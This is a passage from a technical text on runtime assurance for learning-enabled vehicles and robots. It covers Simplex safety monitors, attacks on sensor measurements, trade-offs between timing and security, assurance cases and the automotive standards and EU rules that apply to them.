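A system may also have to change its limits when a sensor fails. In an example from de Niz, a vehicle that brakes at 10 metres per second squared may travel at 20 metres per second while its laser scanner works, because it can stop within the scanner's 20-metre range. Its backup sonar has a range of only 5 metres, which is enough for 10 metres per second. If the scanner fails at full speed, the vehicle brakes immediately and switches to the sonar's limits once it has slowed to 10 metres per second. By then it has travelled 15 of the 20 metres that the scanner last showed to be clear, which leaves the 5 metres it needs to stop.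 This calculation allows no time to react, so detecting the failure a tenth of a second late would use up 2 of those 5 metres.

### Safe regions calculated in advance or while driving

Checking whether the system's state is inside a precomputed ellipsoid takes almost no time, but the ellipsoid must be valid in every condition the system might meet. Suppose a robot's trusted controller can recover from up to 0.9 metres left or 0.5 metres right of its path on a left-hand bend, and from up to 0.5 metres left or 0.9 metres right on a right-hand bend. A single region for both bends can extend only 0.5 metres each way. The monitor will therefore sometimes take over from the network when the trusted controller could still have recovered from a larger deviation.

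The monitor could instead use reachability analysis, described earlier, to calculate the safe region for the current bend as the robot drives. The monitor would then take over less often, but the calculation takes a lot of computing and its running time is hard to bound. If it does not finish before the next command is due, the monitor has no result to act on.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, calculate a safe region for each narrow range of bends before the robot drives, which takes about 100 minutes for each version of the trusted controller. During the drive, the monitor estimates which bends are coming up and looks up the stored regions, without needing a new proof, to allow only states that are safe for all of those bends.

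The monitor estimates how sharply the planned path bends by fitting a circle to nearby points, and this estimate can be wrong. Using many points smooths out noise but can make a sharp corner look gentler than it is, so the monitor may take over too late. If it uses few points, noise can look like a corner and cause a needless takeover.

Their design also has two trusted controllers, hence the name "multi-candidate". One drives at 1 metre per second and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 metres per second and recovers faster. The network may keep driving as long as at least one of them could recover. Jäger and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path, with a fault that reversed its steering. With both controllers available, the monitor took over at an average of 0.44 metres from the path, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres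 when only one or the other was available. The robot stayed within 1 metre of its path in every run.

On the physical robot, the result depended on how far ahead the monitor predicted the current command's effect. The next table covers circular paths, again with steering faults.

| Prediction | Largest distance from the path | Did the robot stay within 1 metre? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle (0.05 s) | 11.4 m | In no configuration |
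| 5 cycles (0.25 s) | 2.3 m | In no configuration |
| 10 cycles (0.5 s) | 1.1 m | With either controller alone, but not always with both |
| 15 cycles (0.75 s) | 0.7 m | In every configuration |

Predicting one cycle ahead was enough in the simulation because it ran on the same equations used to derive the safe regions. The real robot also had wheel slip and other effects that the equations left out. Adding the missing one-step prediction to the pendulum would therefore complete the proof for the model, but might not make the physical pendulum safe.

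The longer prediction also makes the monitor take over earlier, which removes some of the freedom that the second controller was meant to provide. With a prediction of 10 cycles, the combination of controllers broke the limit, although each was safe by itself.

Jäger and colleagues then used the monitor to supervise a neural network trained to copy a human driver. Over three runs on an outdoor course, with a prediction horizon of 12 cycles, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. Excluding takeovers at the start and finish, the monitor took over about once per run, for at most about a second.

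The monitor's decisions took 0.0281 milliseconds on average, in a control period of 50 milliseconds. The longest of 81,749 decisions took 4.13 milliseconds, nearly 150 times the average. That is only about 8% of the period, but it is another observed maximum, and Jäger and colleagues say that the gap needs a formal timing analysis. A decision that slow would not fit into the pendulum's 4-millisecond period, so a monitor whose delay is negligible on one machine may be too slow for another.

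### Letting learned outputs into the safety layer

A car's monitor also has to know whether something is in the way. An earlier design called Perception Simplex uses a conventional algorithm to find obstacles in laser scans. Its developers proved that it detects any obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the algorithm. More distant obstacles have to be taller.

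This condition also sets a maximum safe speed. If *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.1 metres, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect a half-metre obstacle from 40 metres away. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from about 25 metres per second. If the scanner measures only twice a second, the car may travel for half a second before it detects the obstacle, and the safe speed falls to about 22 metres per second.

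Perception Simplex stops the car whenever the learned software misses an obstacle that the laser algorithm classifies as dangerous. The algorithm has no information about lanes, so the car may also stop for an obstacle in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the lane markings that the learned software detects. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything beyond the adjacent lanes.

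Safety standards normally keep unverifiable learned outputs out of the safety layer, because an error in one could disable the protection. Bansal and colleagues use a diagram of the dependencies between functions to derive a rule for exceptions. The safety layer may use a learned output, such as lane detection, that neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. It may not use the output of a step that prepares images for the detector, because one fault there could cause both the detector and the safety layer to miss obstacles. The rule also excludes outputs computed from the detector's results, because using them would create a loop that the proof does not cover.

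If the learned obstacle detector fails but lane detection is correct, the car is provably as safe as under Perception Simplex. The proof also assumes that the sensors work, that obstacles are stationary or moving away, that the laser algorithm is within its proven limits, and that the car starts in a state from which it can always brake safely.

The new design is riskier when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane error alone causes a system failure, *f*₂ the probability that a missed obstacle causes one when there is no working safety layer, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer.

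| Design | Probability of failure when both functions are wrong | If *f*₁ = 0.1, *f*₂ = 0.9, *f*₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 51% |
| Learned software alone | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 91% |

Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, but with these invented numbers it is large. The risk also depends on how often the two functions fail together. In their test system, a single end-to-end model produces both outputs from the same camera and laser data. Neither output depends on the other, but glare or an attack on the camera might corrupt both.

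To compare the designs, the experimenters ran each one 10 times in a driving simulator with no other traffic. They made the learned software miss a stationary obstacle by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road.

| Position of the missed obstacle | Learned software alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the car's lane | Collided in every run | No collisions, but never finished | No collisions, but never finished |
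| In the next lane | Finished 10 of 10 | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished 7 of 10 |

If the two Simplex designs were equally likely to finish, a gap at least this large in favour of the new one would occur in about one in 100 such experiments, so the improvement is probably real in this scenario. But the tests were run assuming correct lane detection, so they measured the benefit of using lane detection but not the added risk.

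Synergistic Simplex can also send information in the other direction, with the safety layer reporting the missed obstacle to the planner and requesting a new plan. The car brakes only if that plan also fails the safety check. In a second simulator, cars given this information finished 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in their lane. The planner must deliver the new plan before the car is so close to the obstacle that the safety layer must brake. The proof does not limit how long replanning may take, so designers would have to add a deadline. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested both directions in one system.

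### When the monitor's own measurements are false

A monitor can make the wrong decision if an attacker controls its measurements. In the earlier example, a car had two distance sensors, reading 40 and 25 metres, and a speed sensor, and one of the three was corrupted. Suppose the monitor must brake within 30 metres of the wall. If it uses the higher reading, the car may crash. Always using the lower reading keeps the car safe, but lets the attacker make it brake at any time by forging a low reading.

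*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves when a monitor can avoid this choice. The proof assumes that the plant follows a linear model exactly, that measurements have no noise, and that an attacker controls up to *q* of them and can also influence the learned controller. The monitor may hand over only when the plant has really left its permitted region. Under this rule, it can guarantee safety if and only if the measurements that remain after removing any 2*q* still determine the quantity that safety depends on.

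This condition resembles the one Shoukry and Tabuada proved for recovering a system's full state, but it is weaker. If the car's monitor only enforces a speed limit, it can tolerate one corrupted sensor, because any one of the three sensors is enough to determine speed. A distance sensor is enough because speed can be calculated from how quickly the distance changes. The monitor could not tolerate a corrupted sensor if it had to check distance.

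Al-Eryani considers a mobile phone network in which a learned controller moves traffic between radio cells and a trusted controller takes over if a cell is close to overload. Some measurements come from phones, which an attacker may own, and others from counters inside the base stations, which the attacker cannot forge. The main example is a simulated ring of six cells with six phone-based measurements.

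| What the monitor protects | Trusted counters | Corrupted measurements it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell | 2 | 1 |
| One particular cell | 2 | 2 |
| Total traffic | 2 | 3 |
| Every cell | 3 | All 6 phone-based measurements |

The third counter makes such a difference because three counters are enough to determine the state of all six cells, so the monitor can ignore the phones.

If there are too few reliable measurements, the monitor can still be safe if it works out every state that could explain the measurements and hands over control when any of those states is outside the permitted region. In one simulated attack, this kept the load below 58% of the limit. A monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation never handed over control, and the load reached 53 times the limit.

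The cautious monitor also has to correct for its own delay, because the state changes while it takes the several successive measurements it needs to work out that state. Without this correction, the same monitor let the load reach 18 times the limit.

An attacker can still force a handover from the learned controller to the trusted one by pushing the plant towards the edge of its permitted region. The harm depends on how the trusted controller responds. If it keeps the plant running at lower performance, the attacker has only switched off the learned controller. If it stops the plant, the attacker can disable the whole machine by triggering a safety stop, as activists did by putting cones on driverless taxis.

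An attacker can also overload a cell with real phone traffic. The monitor then receives true measurements and correctly switches control to the trusted controller, but that controller may be unable to handle the load. In a simulation by Al-Eryani, it coped with two extra sessions per period but failed with five.

These results come from mathematics and simulation, mostly on the six-cell ring, and are sensitive to the model. When Al-Eryani fitted a model to simulated data with an error of about 0.1%, the calculated number of corrupted measurements that the system could tolerate rose from one to three, though the plant had not changed. An engineer who relied on that figure would have too few trusted sensors. Al-Eryani therefore recommends counting a measurement set as sufficient only if it determines the state by a specified margin.

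The condition also reveals a weakness in the pendulum and the rover. The hypervisor stops an attacker in Linux from changing the monitor's measurements, but not one who spoofs a sensor from outside. The rover's monitor relies on a single laser scanner, and the pendulum has only one sensor for each angle. Neither system has redundant measurements, so by this reasoning a single corrupted sensor could cause either monitor to hand over control too late or needlessly.

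## Setting the balance and arguing for it in an assurance case

A monitor limits the harm a network can do, but engineers still have to decide how large the network should be and how many sensor readings to authenticate. They also have to justify those decisions to others, such as regulators.

### Meeting the safety limit first

Agrawal, Baruah and Burns (2020), in *The Safe and Effective Use of Learning-Enabled Components in Safety-Critical Systems*, treat safety as a hard constraint, which the system must meet in all conditions. Among the choices that meet it, they pick the one that performs best in typical conditions, which exclude extremely unlikely behaviour.

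They consider a computation with several stages and a choice of programs for each. Each program takes some time and produces a value that measures the quality of its result. The computation is safe if the values add up to at least a target. Their example has two stages and a target of 10.

| Program | Stage | Value in all conditions | Value in typical conditions | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
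| A | 1 | At least 6 | At least 7 | 30 |
| B | 1 | At least 4 | At least 6 | 10 |
| C | 2 | At least 7 | At least 8 | 50 |
| D | 2 | At least 4 | At least 4 | 20 |
| E | 2 | At least 3 | At least 6 | 10 |

If engineers fix both programs in advance, A followed by D is the fastest safe choice. It always reaches a value of 10 and takes at most 50 units of time. But the system can instead start with B, measure the value it produced and then choose the second program. B typically produces 6, so D can supply the remaining 4, and the total time is at most 30. If B produces only 4, the system has to run C, and the total time can reach 60.

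Starting with B is safe because C can always make up the difference. In general, let *V*′ be the value still needed, *v* the value that a program always produces, and Δ the most that the later stages can guarantee. The program is a safe choice if and only if

*v* + Δ ≥ *V*′.

For B, this is 4 + 7 ≥ 10.

Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. But engineers can do the slow part before the system runs and store the results in a table. The system then only has to look up its next program.

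In *Minimizing Execution Duration in the Presence of Learning-Enabled Components*, Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues (2020) simulated ten-stage computations with randomly generated times and values. Their strategies for choosing which program to run were up to ten times as fast as always running the one with the highest guaranteed value. The simple rule of picking the safe program with the shortest typical time did almost as well as the best strategy. The simulations included no real neural networks.

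The method needs a guaranteed minimum value for each learned component. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that developing tools to find these minimums will take a large effort, but they see no other way to use such components safely. The method also assumes that the values can be added up, which is a strong assumption because good planning cannot make up for a pedestrian that the perception stage missed.

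The example also treats time as a goal rather than a limit. With a deadline of 55, starting with B would no longer be safe, because the total could reach 60. A car that must brake in time needs the deadline among its hard constraints.

### Six designs for a braking car

The following example applies the same idea to a car, using invented numbers. A neural network recognises obstacles in camera images, and a separate sensor measures how far away they are. The engineers can choose a small, medium or large network, and can authenticate every distance reading or only every fifth one.

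The car travels at 20 metres per second, and an obstacle comes into view 40 metres ahead. Braking takes 25 metres. Let *R* be the longest time in seconds from the obstacle's appearance until the brakes act. Let *e* be the largest error in metres that an attacker can cause in the distance reading without setting off an alarm, since a car that overestimates the distance stops that much too late. The distance to spare is

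40 − 25 − 20*R* − *e*.

The small network misses 8 obstacles in 10,000 and causes 6 unnecessary stops per 1,000 kilometres. The medium network misses 3 and causes 3, and the large network misses 1 and causes 1. The engineers decided in advance that the distance to spare must not be negative and that the network may miss at most 3 obstacles in 10,000.

| Network | Readings authenticated | *R* | *e* | Distance to spare | Within both limits? | Weighted score |
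|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | All | 0.30 s | 0 m | 9 m | No, misses too many | 53 |
| Small | 1 in 5 | 0.25 s | 1 m | 9 m | No, misses too many | 34 |
| Medium | All | 0.55 s | 0 m | 4 m | Yes | 71 |
| Medium | 1 in 5 | 0.45 s | 1 m | 5 m | Yes | 54 |
| Large | All | 0.85 s | 0 m | −2 m | No, stops too late | 74 |
| Large | 1 in 5 | 0.65 s | 1 m | 1 m | Yes | 59 |

Three designs remain. The large network with one reading in five authenticated causes the fewest unnecessary stops, so it performs best in typical conditions. But its spare metre allows for only 0.05 seconds of extra delay. If 0.65 seconds is the longest time observed, and not a proved bound, a slightly slower run would be enough to cause a collision.

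Engineers who require at least 3 metres to spare would choose the medium network. With that network, authenticating every reading leaves 1 metre less to spare than authenticating one in five, because the extra checks take up 2 metres of travel and prevent an error of only 1 metre. But the error is limited to 1 metre only if the attacker wants to avoid an alarm. The engineers might reasonably accept the smaller margin to avoid relying on the attacker's wanting this, and the rest of the example assumes that they authenticate every reading.

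### How a weighted score hides a collision

The last column of the table shows the result if the engineers combined accuracy, security and timing into one score. Accuracy starts at 100 and loses 10 points for each obstacle missed in 10,000. Security is the percentage of readings authenticated. Timing falls from 100 for an instant reaction to 0 for a reaction time of one second. Accuracy counts for half of the total, and security and timing for a quarter each.

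The large network with every reading authenticated gets the highest score, 74, because its high marks for accuracy and security outweigh its timing mark of 15. Yet it is the only design that always hits the obstacle if its reaction takes the longest time allowed for. It then needs 2 metres more than it has to stop, so the impact is at about 5.7 metres per second, as in the earlier example of a delayed car.

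With equal weights, the medium network would score highest instead. But changing the weights does not solve the problem, because a large enough advantage in one attribute can still make up for a failure in another. A weighted score is safer for ranking designs that have already met every limit.

### Analysing attacks and failures together

The limits in this example come from a hazard that both attacks and accidental failures can cause. An attack-fault tree is one way to analyse these causes together. A fault tree starts with a harmful event and works back to the failures that could cause it, while an attack tree breaks an attacker's goal into steps. An attack-fault tree joins the two wherever an attack would cause a failure.

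Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, use the example of a drone that crashes into a person. The cause may be a damaged rotor, a miscalculated path or lost messages, with illustrative probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5. If these are independent, the probability of a crash is

1 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 88%.

An attacker can also cause lost messages by flooding the drone's software with traffic. If such an attack independently succeeds half the time, the probability of losing messages rises to 75% and the probability of a crash to 94%.

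Their toolchain, SAFT-GT, builds these trees semi-automatically from the system's data flow, its hardware and software, and public databases of known vulnerabilities. It can update the risk estimate while the drone flies, which might lead the drone to abandon a mission and return. Pekaric and colleagues report that the process is fast enough to run during flight and that experts found the toolchain relevant.

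The toolchain's weak point is its estimate of the probability of an attack. It uses a public score that estimates how likely someone is to exploit a vulnerability within a year of its disclosure. The score does not account for any particular attacker's interest in this drone. Pekaric and colleagues left out attacker profiles because experts would have to write them by hand and might get them wrong, though users can add them. A database of software flaws is also unlikely to list a blind spot in one drone's neural network.

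### Keeping the analyses separate but synchronised

The Safety-Security Assurance Framework, proposed by Johnson and Kelly, keeps safety and security analyses largely separate. According to Zhao, the two teams differ in their processes, information, language and professional outlook, so each continues its own work and exchanges information with the other at set points.

For the braking car, the safety team might start by giving the security team its list of hazards and telling it that the car has 0.75 seconds before it must brake. The security team would reply with the attacks that could cause each hazard and the time each defence needs. The teams would repeat the exchange before finalising the design and before each software update. If the security team proposed a slower signature check, the safety team would recalculate the stopping distance before anyone installed the new check.

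A unified analysis of safety and security makes it easier to find a cause that affects both, such as a processor shared by the network and the signature check, and avoids contradictory sets of requirements. But it can force different kinds of evidence into one form, as when a tree includes a probability for an attack that nobody has tried. Separate teams can use methods suited to each problem and respond to new attacks at their own pace, but they may miss anything that neither team thinks to tell the other.

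The evidence does not settle which approach works better. The expert surveys and timing tests of SAFT-GT do not show whether it finds more problems than two separate teams would, and Zhao argues for keeping the concepts apart without testing this in an experiment. Researchers could compare the approaches fairly by giving both kinds of team the same system, with known conflicts hidden in it, and counting how many each team finds.

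Both approaches require a safety argument to cover attacks. Zhao cites guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority that a safety case is incomplete if it leaves out the effects of security.

### Writing down what each component relies on

Engineers can record these dependencies in contracts, which state what a component guarantees and the assumptions under which the guarantee holds. Zheng and colleagues recommend contracts for learned components, with assumptions about factors such as sensor quality, operating conditions and latency. Their examples do not include an attacker model, so the contracts below add one. As noted earlier, *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* found few assumptions about neural components, and recording them in contracts would help fill that gap.

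| Component | Assumption about inputs | Assumption about attackers | Assumption about latency | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Clear images of a dry road in daylight | Nobody has altered the scene or the image | An image arrives within 0.10 s of the obstacle's appearance | Reports the obstacle within 0.30 s, except for at most 3 in 10,000 |
| Controller with signature check | Each reading has a tag and a counter | The attacker has no key and cannot deceive the sensor itself | At most one reading per cycle needs a check | Uses only genuine readings and requests braking within 0.10 s |
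| Brakes | Tyres and road surface as tested | Only the controller can send commands | A command arrives without further delay | Act within 0.05 s and slow the car by at least 8 m/s² |

The times add up to the 0.55 seconds in the design table. For the whole system to meet its requirement, every assumption needs support from another component's guarantee or from separate evidence about the surroundings.

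The network's contract fails this test. It assumes that nobody has altered the scene, but the signature check covers only distance readings, so no component protects the camera from a printed patch. The engineers must add a defence or a second way of detecting obstacles, or state that their claim excludes such attacks.

The controller's latency assumption also needs support. An attacker who floods the controller with forged messages could make it check many authentication tags in one cycle. Capping the checks per cycle keeps the calculation within its time limit, but the attacker might then prevent genuine readings from being checked. The controller therefore needs a safe response, such as slowing down, when no genuine reading gets through.

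### A claim that the vehicle stops before an obstacle

An assurance case turns these contracts into an argument. The top claim here is that a vehicle travelling at up to 20 metres per second on a dry road in daylight stops before reaching a stationary obstacle that comes into view 40 metres ahead. The argument is that the vehicle travels at most 11 metres before the brakes act and at most 25 metres while braking, so it stops within 36 metres. This argument depends on four smaller claims.

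| Supporting claim | Evidence needed | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: the network misses at most 3 obstacles in 10,000 | 10,000 independent trials without a miss, for 95% confidence | Trials that do not represent the road, or a printed patch |
| Authentication: the controller uses only genuine readings | A check of the protocol's proof, a review of key storage and attempted break-ins | A stolen key, or an attack on the sensor itself |
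| Latency: the brakes act within 0.55 s | Proved execution times, response-time analysis and measurements of the camera and brakes | A program or clock speed that the analysis left out |
| Braking: the car slows by at least 8 m/s² | Track tests with worn tyres and a full load | Rain, ice or a brake fault |

The evidence does not support the top claim, because the network may miss up to 3 obstacles in 10,000. The engineers can either state this rate and its 95% confidence level in the claim, or add a trusted obstacle detector in a Simplex architecture, with evidence that it catches the obstacles the network misses.

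The four kinds of evidence also range in strength from a proof of response time to a judgement that no attacker has the key. Zheng and colleagues argue against merging such different evidence into a single confidence score.

For the perception branch, engineers can use AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about components trained on labelled examples. AMLAS does not directly cover components that learn by trial and error, so *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for them.

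### What to reopen after a change

The links between claims and evidence show which parts of the argument a change affects.

| Change | Perception evidence | Authentication evidence | Latency evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the network without changing its size | Repeat the trials | Keep | Confirm that the running time is the same |
| Install a larger network | Repeat the trials | Keep | Repeat the analysis for every task on the processor |
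| Patch the security library | Confirm that the network's outputs are the same | Repeat the affected reviews and attacks | Find a new bound for the check and repeat the analysis |
| Someone steals a key | Keep | Withdraw the claim until the keys are replaced | Keep |
| Someone publishes a new printed patch | Test the network against it | Keep | Keep |

The last two rows show that an argument can fail without any change to the car.

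Suppose a patch to the security library makes the signature check 0.03 seconds slower. The total latency rises to 0.58 seconds, so the latency claim is no longer true as written. The distance to spare falls from 4 metres to 3.4, so the top claim still holds and the engineers need to correct only the latency branch. If the check becomes 0.06 seconds slower, only 2.8 metres remain, less than the 3 metres they require, and they must reconsider the design. That delays the security patch, which has risks too, as the pacemaker case showed.

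Zheng and colleagues hope that contracts will allow such local repairs, letting engineers replace a network without reverifying the whole system if the new one meets the same contract. This works only if the contract covers everything other components depend on. For example, a patched library that uses more memory could slow the network through a shared cache even though no contract mentions memory. It is therefore sensible to repeat some whole-car tests after every update.

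### What the standards and the law cover

Road vehicle standards divide the causes of harm among several documents. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers malfunctions. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing is broken. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance, but excludes cybersecurity threats.

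ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets requirements for managing those threats from a vehicle's concept to its decommissioning, without prescribing any particular technology, according to SAE International's *Road Vehicles* (2021). ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

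Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian. ISO 26262 covers the failure if the camera broke, ISO 21448 if a sheet of cardboard caused the neural network to make an error, and ISO/SAE 21434 if an attacker used a printed patch to cause the error. A signature check that blocks forged readings but makes the car brake late concerns more than one of these standards.

Most of the standards are under revision.

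| Standard | Current edition | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | ISO lists a 12-week ballot on a draft of Part 8, dated 14 October 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | ISO marked it for revision in October 2025 and has started a second edition |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Second edition in development |

The *Road vehicles* project record from DIN, the German standards institute, also gives a draft number for Part 2 of ISO 26262. In December 2025, Krzeszewski's *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (2025) reported on the revision of the cybersecurity standard. The same month, HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) described two supporting documents, one of them on assurance levels that set how rigorous the security work must be. HORIBA MIRA expected both documents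 in the first quarter of 2026.

The scope statements of these standards set no common deadline and no rule for choosing between safety, security and timing, though the full texts are much more detailed. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, for example, uses the fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. It also requires organisations to maintain communication between their functional safety and cybersecurity staff, which helps them discover conflicts but does not specify how to resolve them.

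The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closer to addressing conflicts. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 9 requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact and to strike an appropriate balance between them. Neither article defines that balance or sets a response time. Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars and civil aircraft, but the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it makes new rules under the laws for those sectors.

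The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning in a 2024 concept paper, but this guidance is not binding law. Manufacturers of cars and aircraft therefore still have to justify most trade-offs case by case.

### The Foundation Model Assurance Stack

Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many tasks, make this kind of argument harder because nobody can specify everything they should do. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed the Foundation Model Assurance Stack, a framework for systems that use these models. It has three parts and a runtime layer.

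- **Architecture.** The foundation model helps turn camera images into an explicit description of objects and their relations, which other software can check. It does not control the vehicle directly.
- **Testing.** Engineers test whether the whole system meets its requirements, and use the failures to set the thresholds at which a monitor should act.
- **Verification.** Tools prove properties of the parts that are simple enough, such as contracts, interfaces and monitors.
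- **Runtime layer.** A Simplex architecture limits what the learned controller may do.

Foundation models can also help build the assurance case. In the workflow that Zheng and colleagues propose, a model drafts a specification or a monitor, and an independent tool checks the draft. If the check fails, the model uses the error or counterexample to try again. Engineers then have to trust the checker and the requirement, but not the model. For the braking claim, a model might translate "stop before an obstacle" into a formula. A tool could check whether the formula is consistent, but a person would still have to confirm that it means what the engineers intended.

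Researchers have demonstrated parts of this approach in separate projects. The tool TARGET uses a foundation model to turn written traffic rules into a structured form, checks the result and generates driving scenarios for a simulator. Another tool, SAFE, does something similar with accident reports. Other researchers have proved safety properties of a learned emergency-braking controller together with a model of the car. Zheng and colleagues report no experiment with the complete stack.

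Their paper also describes several gaps. If the description of the scene leaves out a pedestrian, the vehicle can hit that person even when all the later software works correctly. Tools can prove some properties in advance but take too long to check them while the vehicle is moving, and thresholds chosen from tests provide no guarantees. There is also no general theory for combining proofs, test statistics and records from the road into a single claim about the system.

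Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers work in stages, beginning with tasks whose results a tool can check, such as translating code or proposing properties for a proof. Researchers would then show that contracts and evidence remain valid when someone replaces a component or conditions change, and later combine design and operating evidence in a case for certifying a complete vehicle. Proving the behaviour of an unrestricted foundation model would come last. Zheng and colleagues do not consider such a proof necessary for deployment if the surrounding system can keep the vehicle safe.
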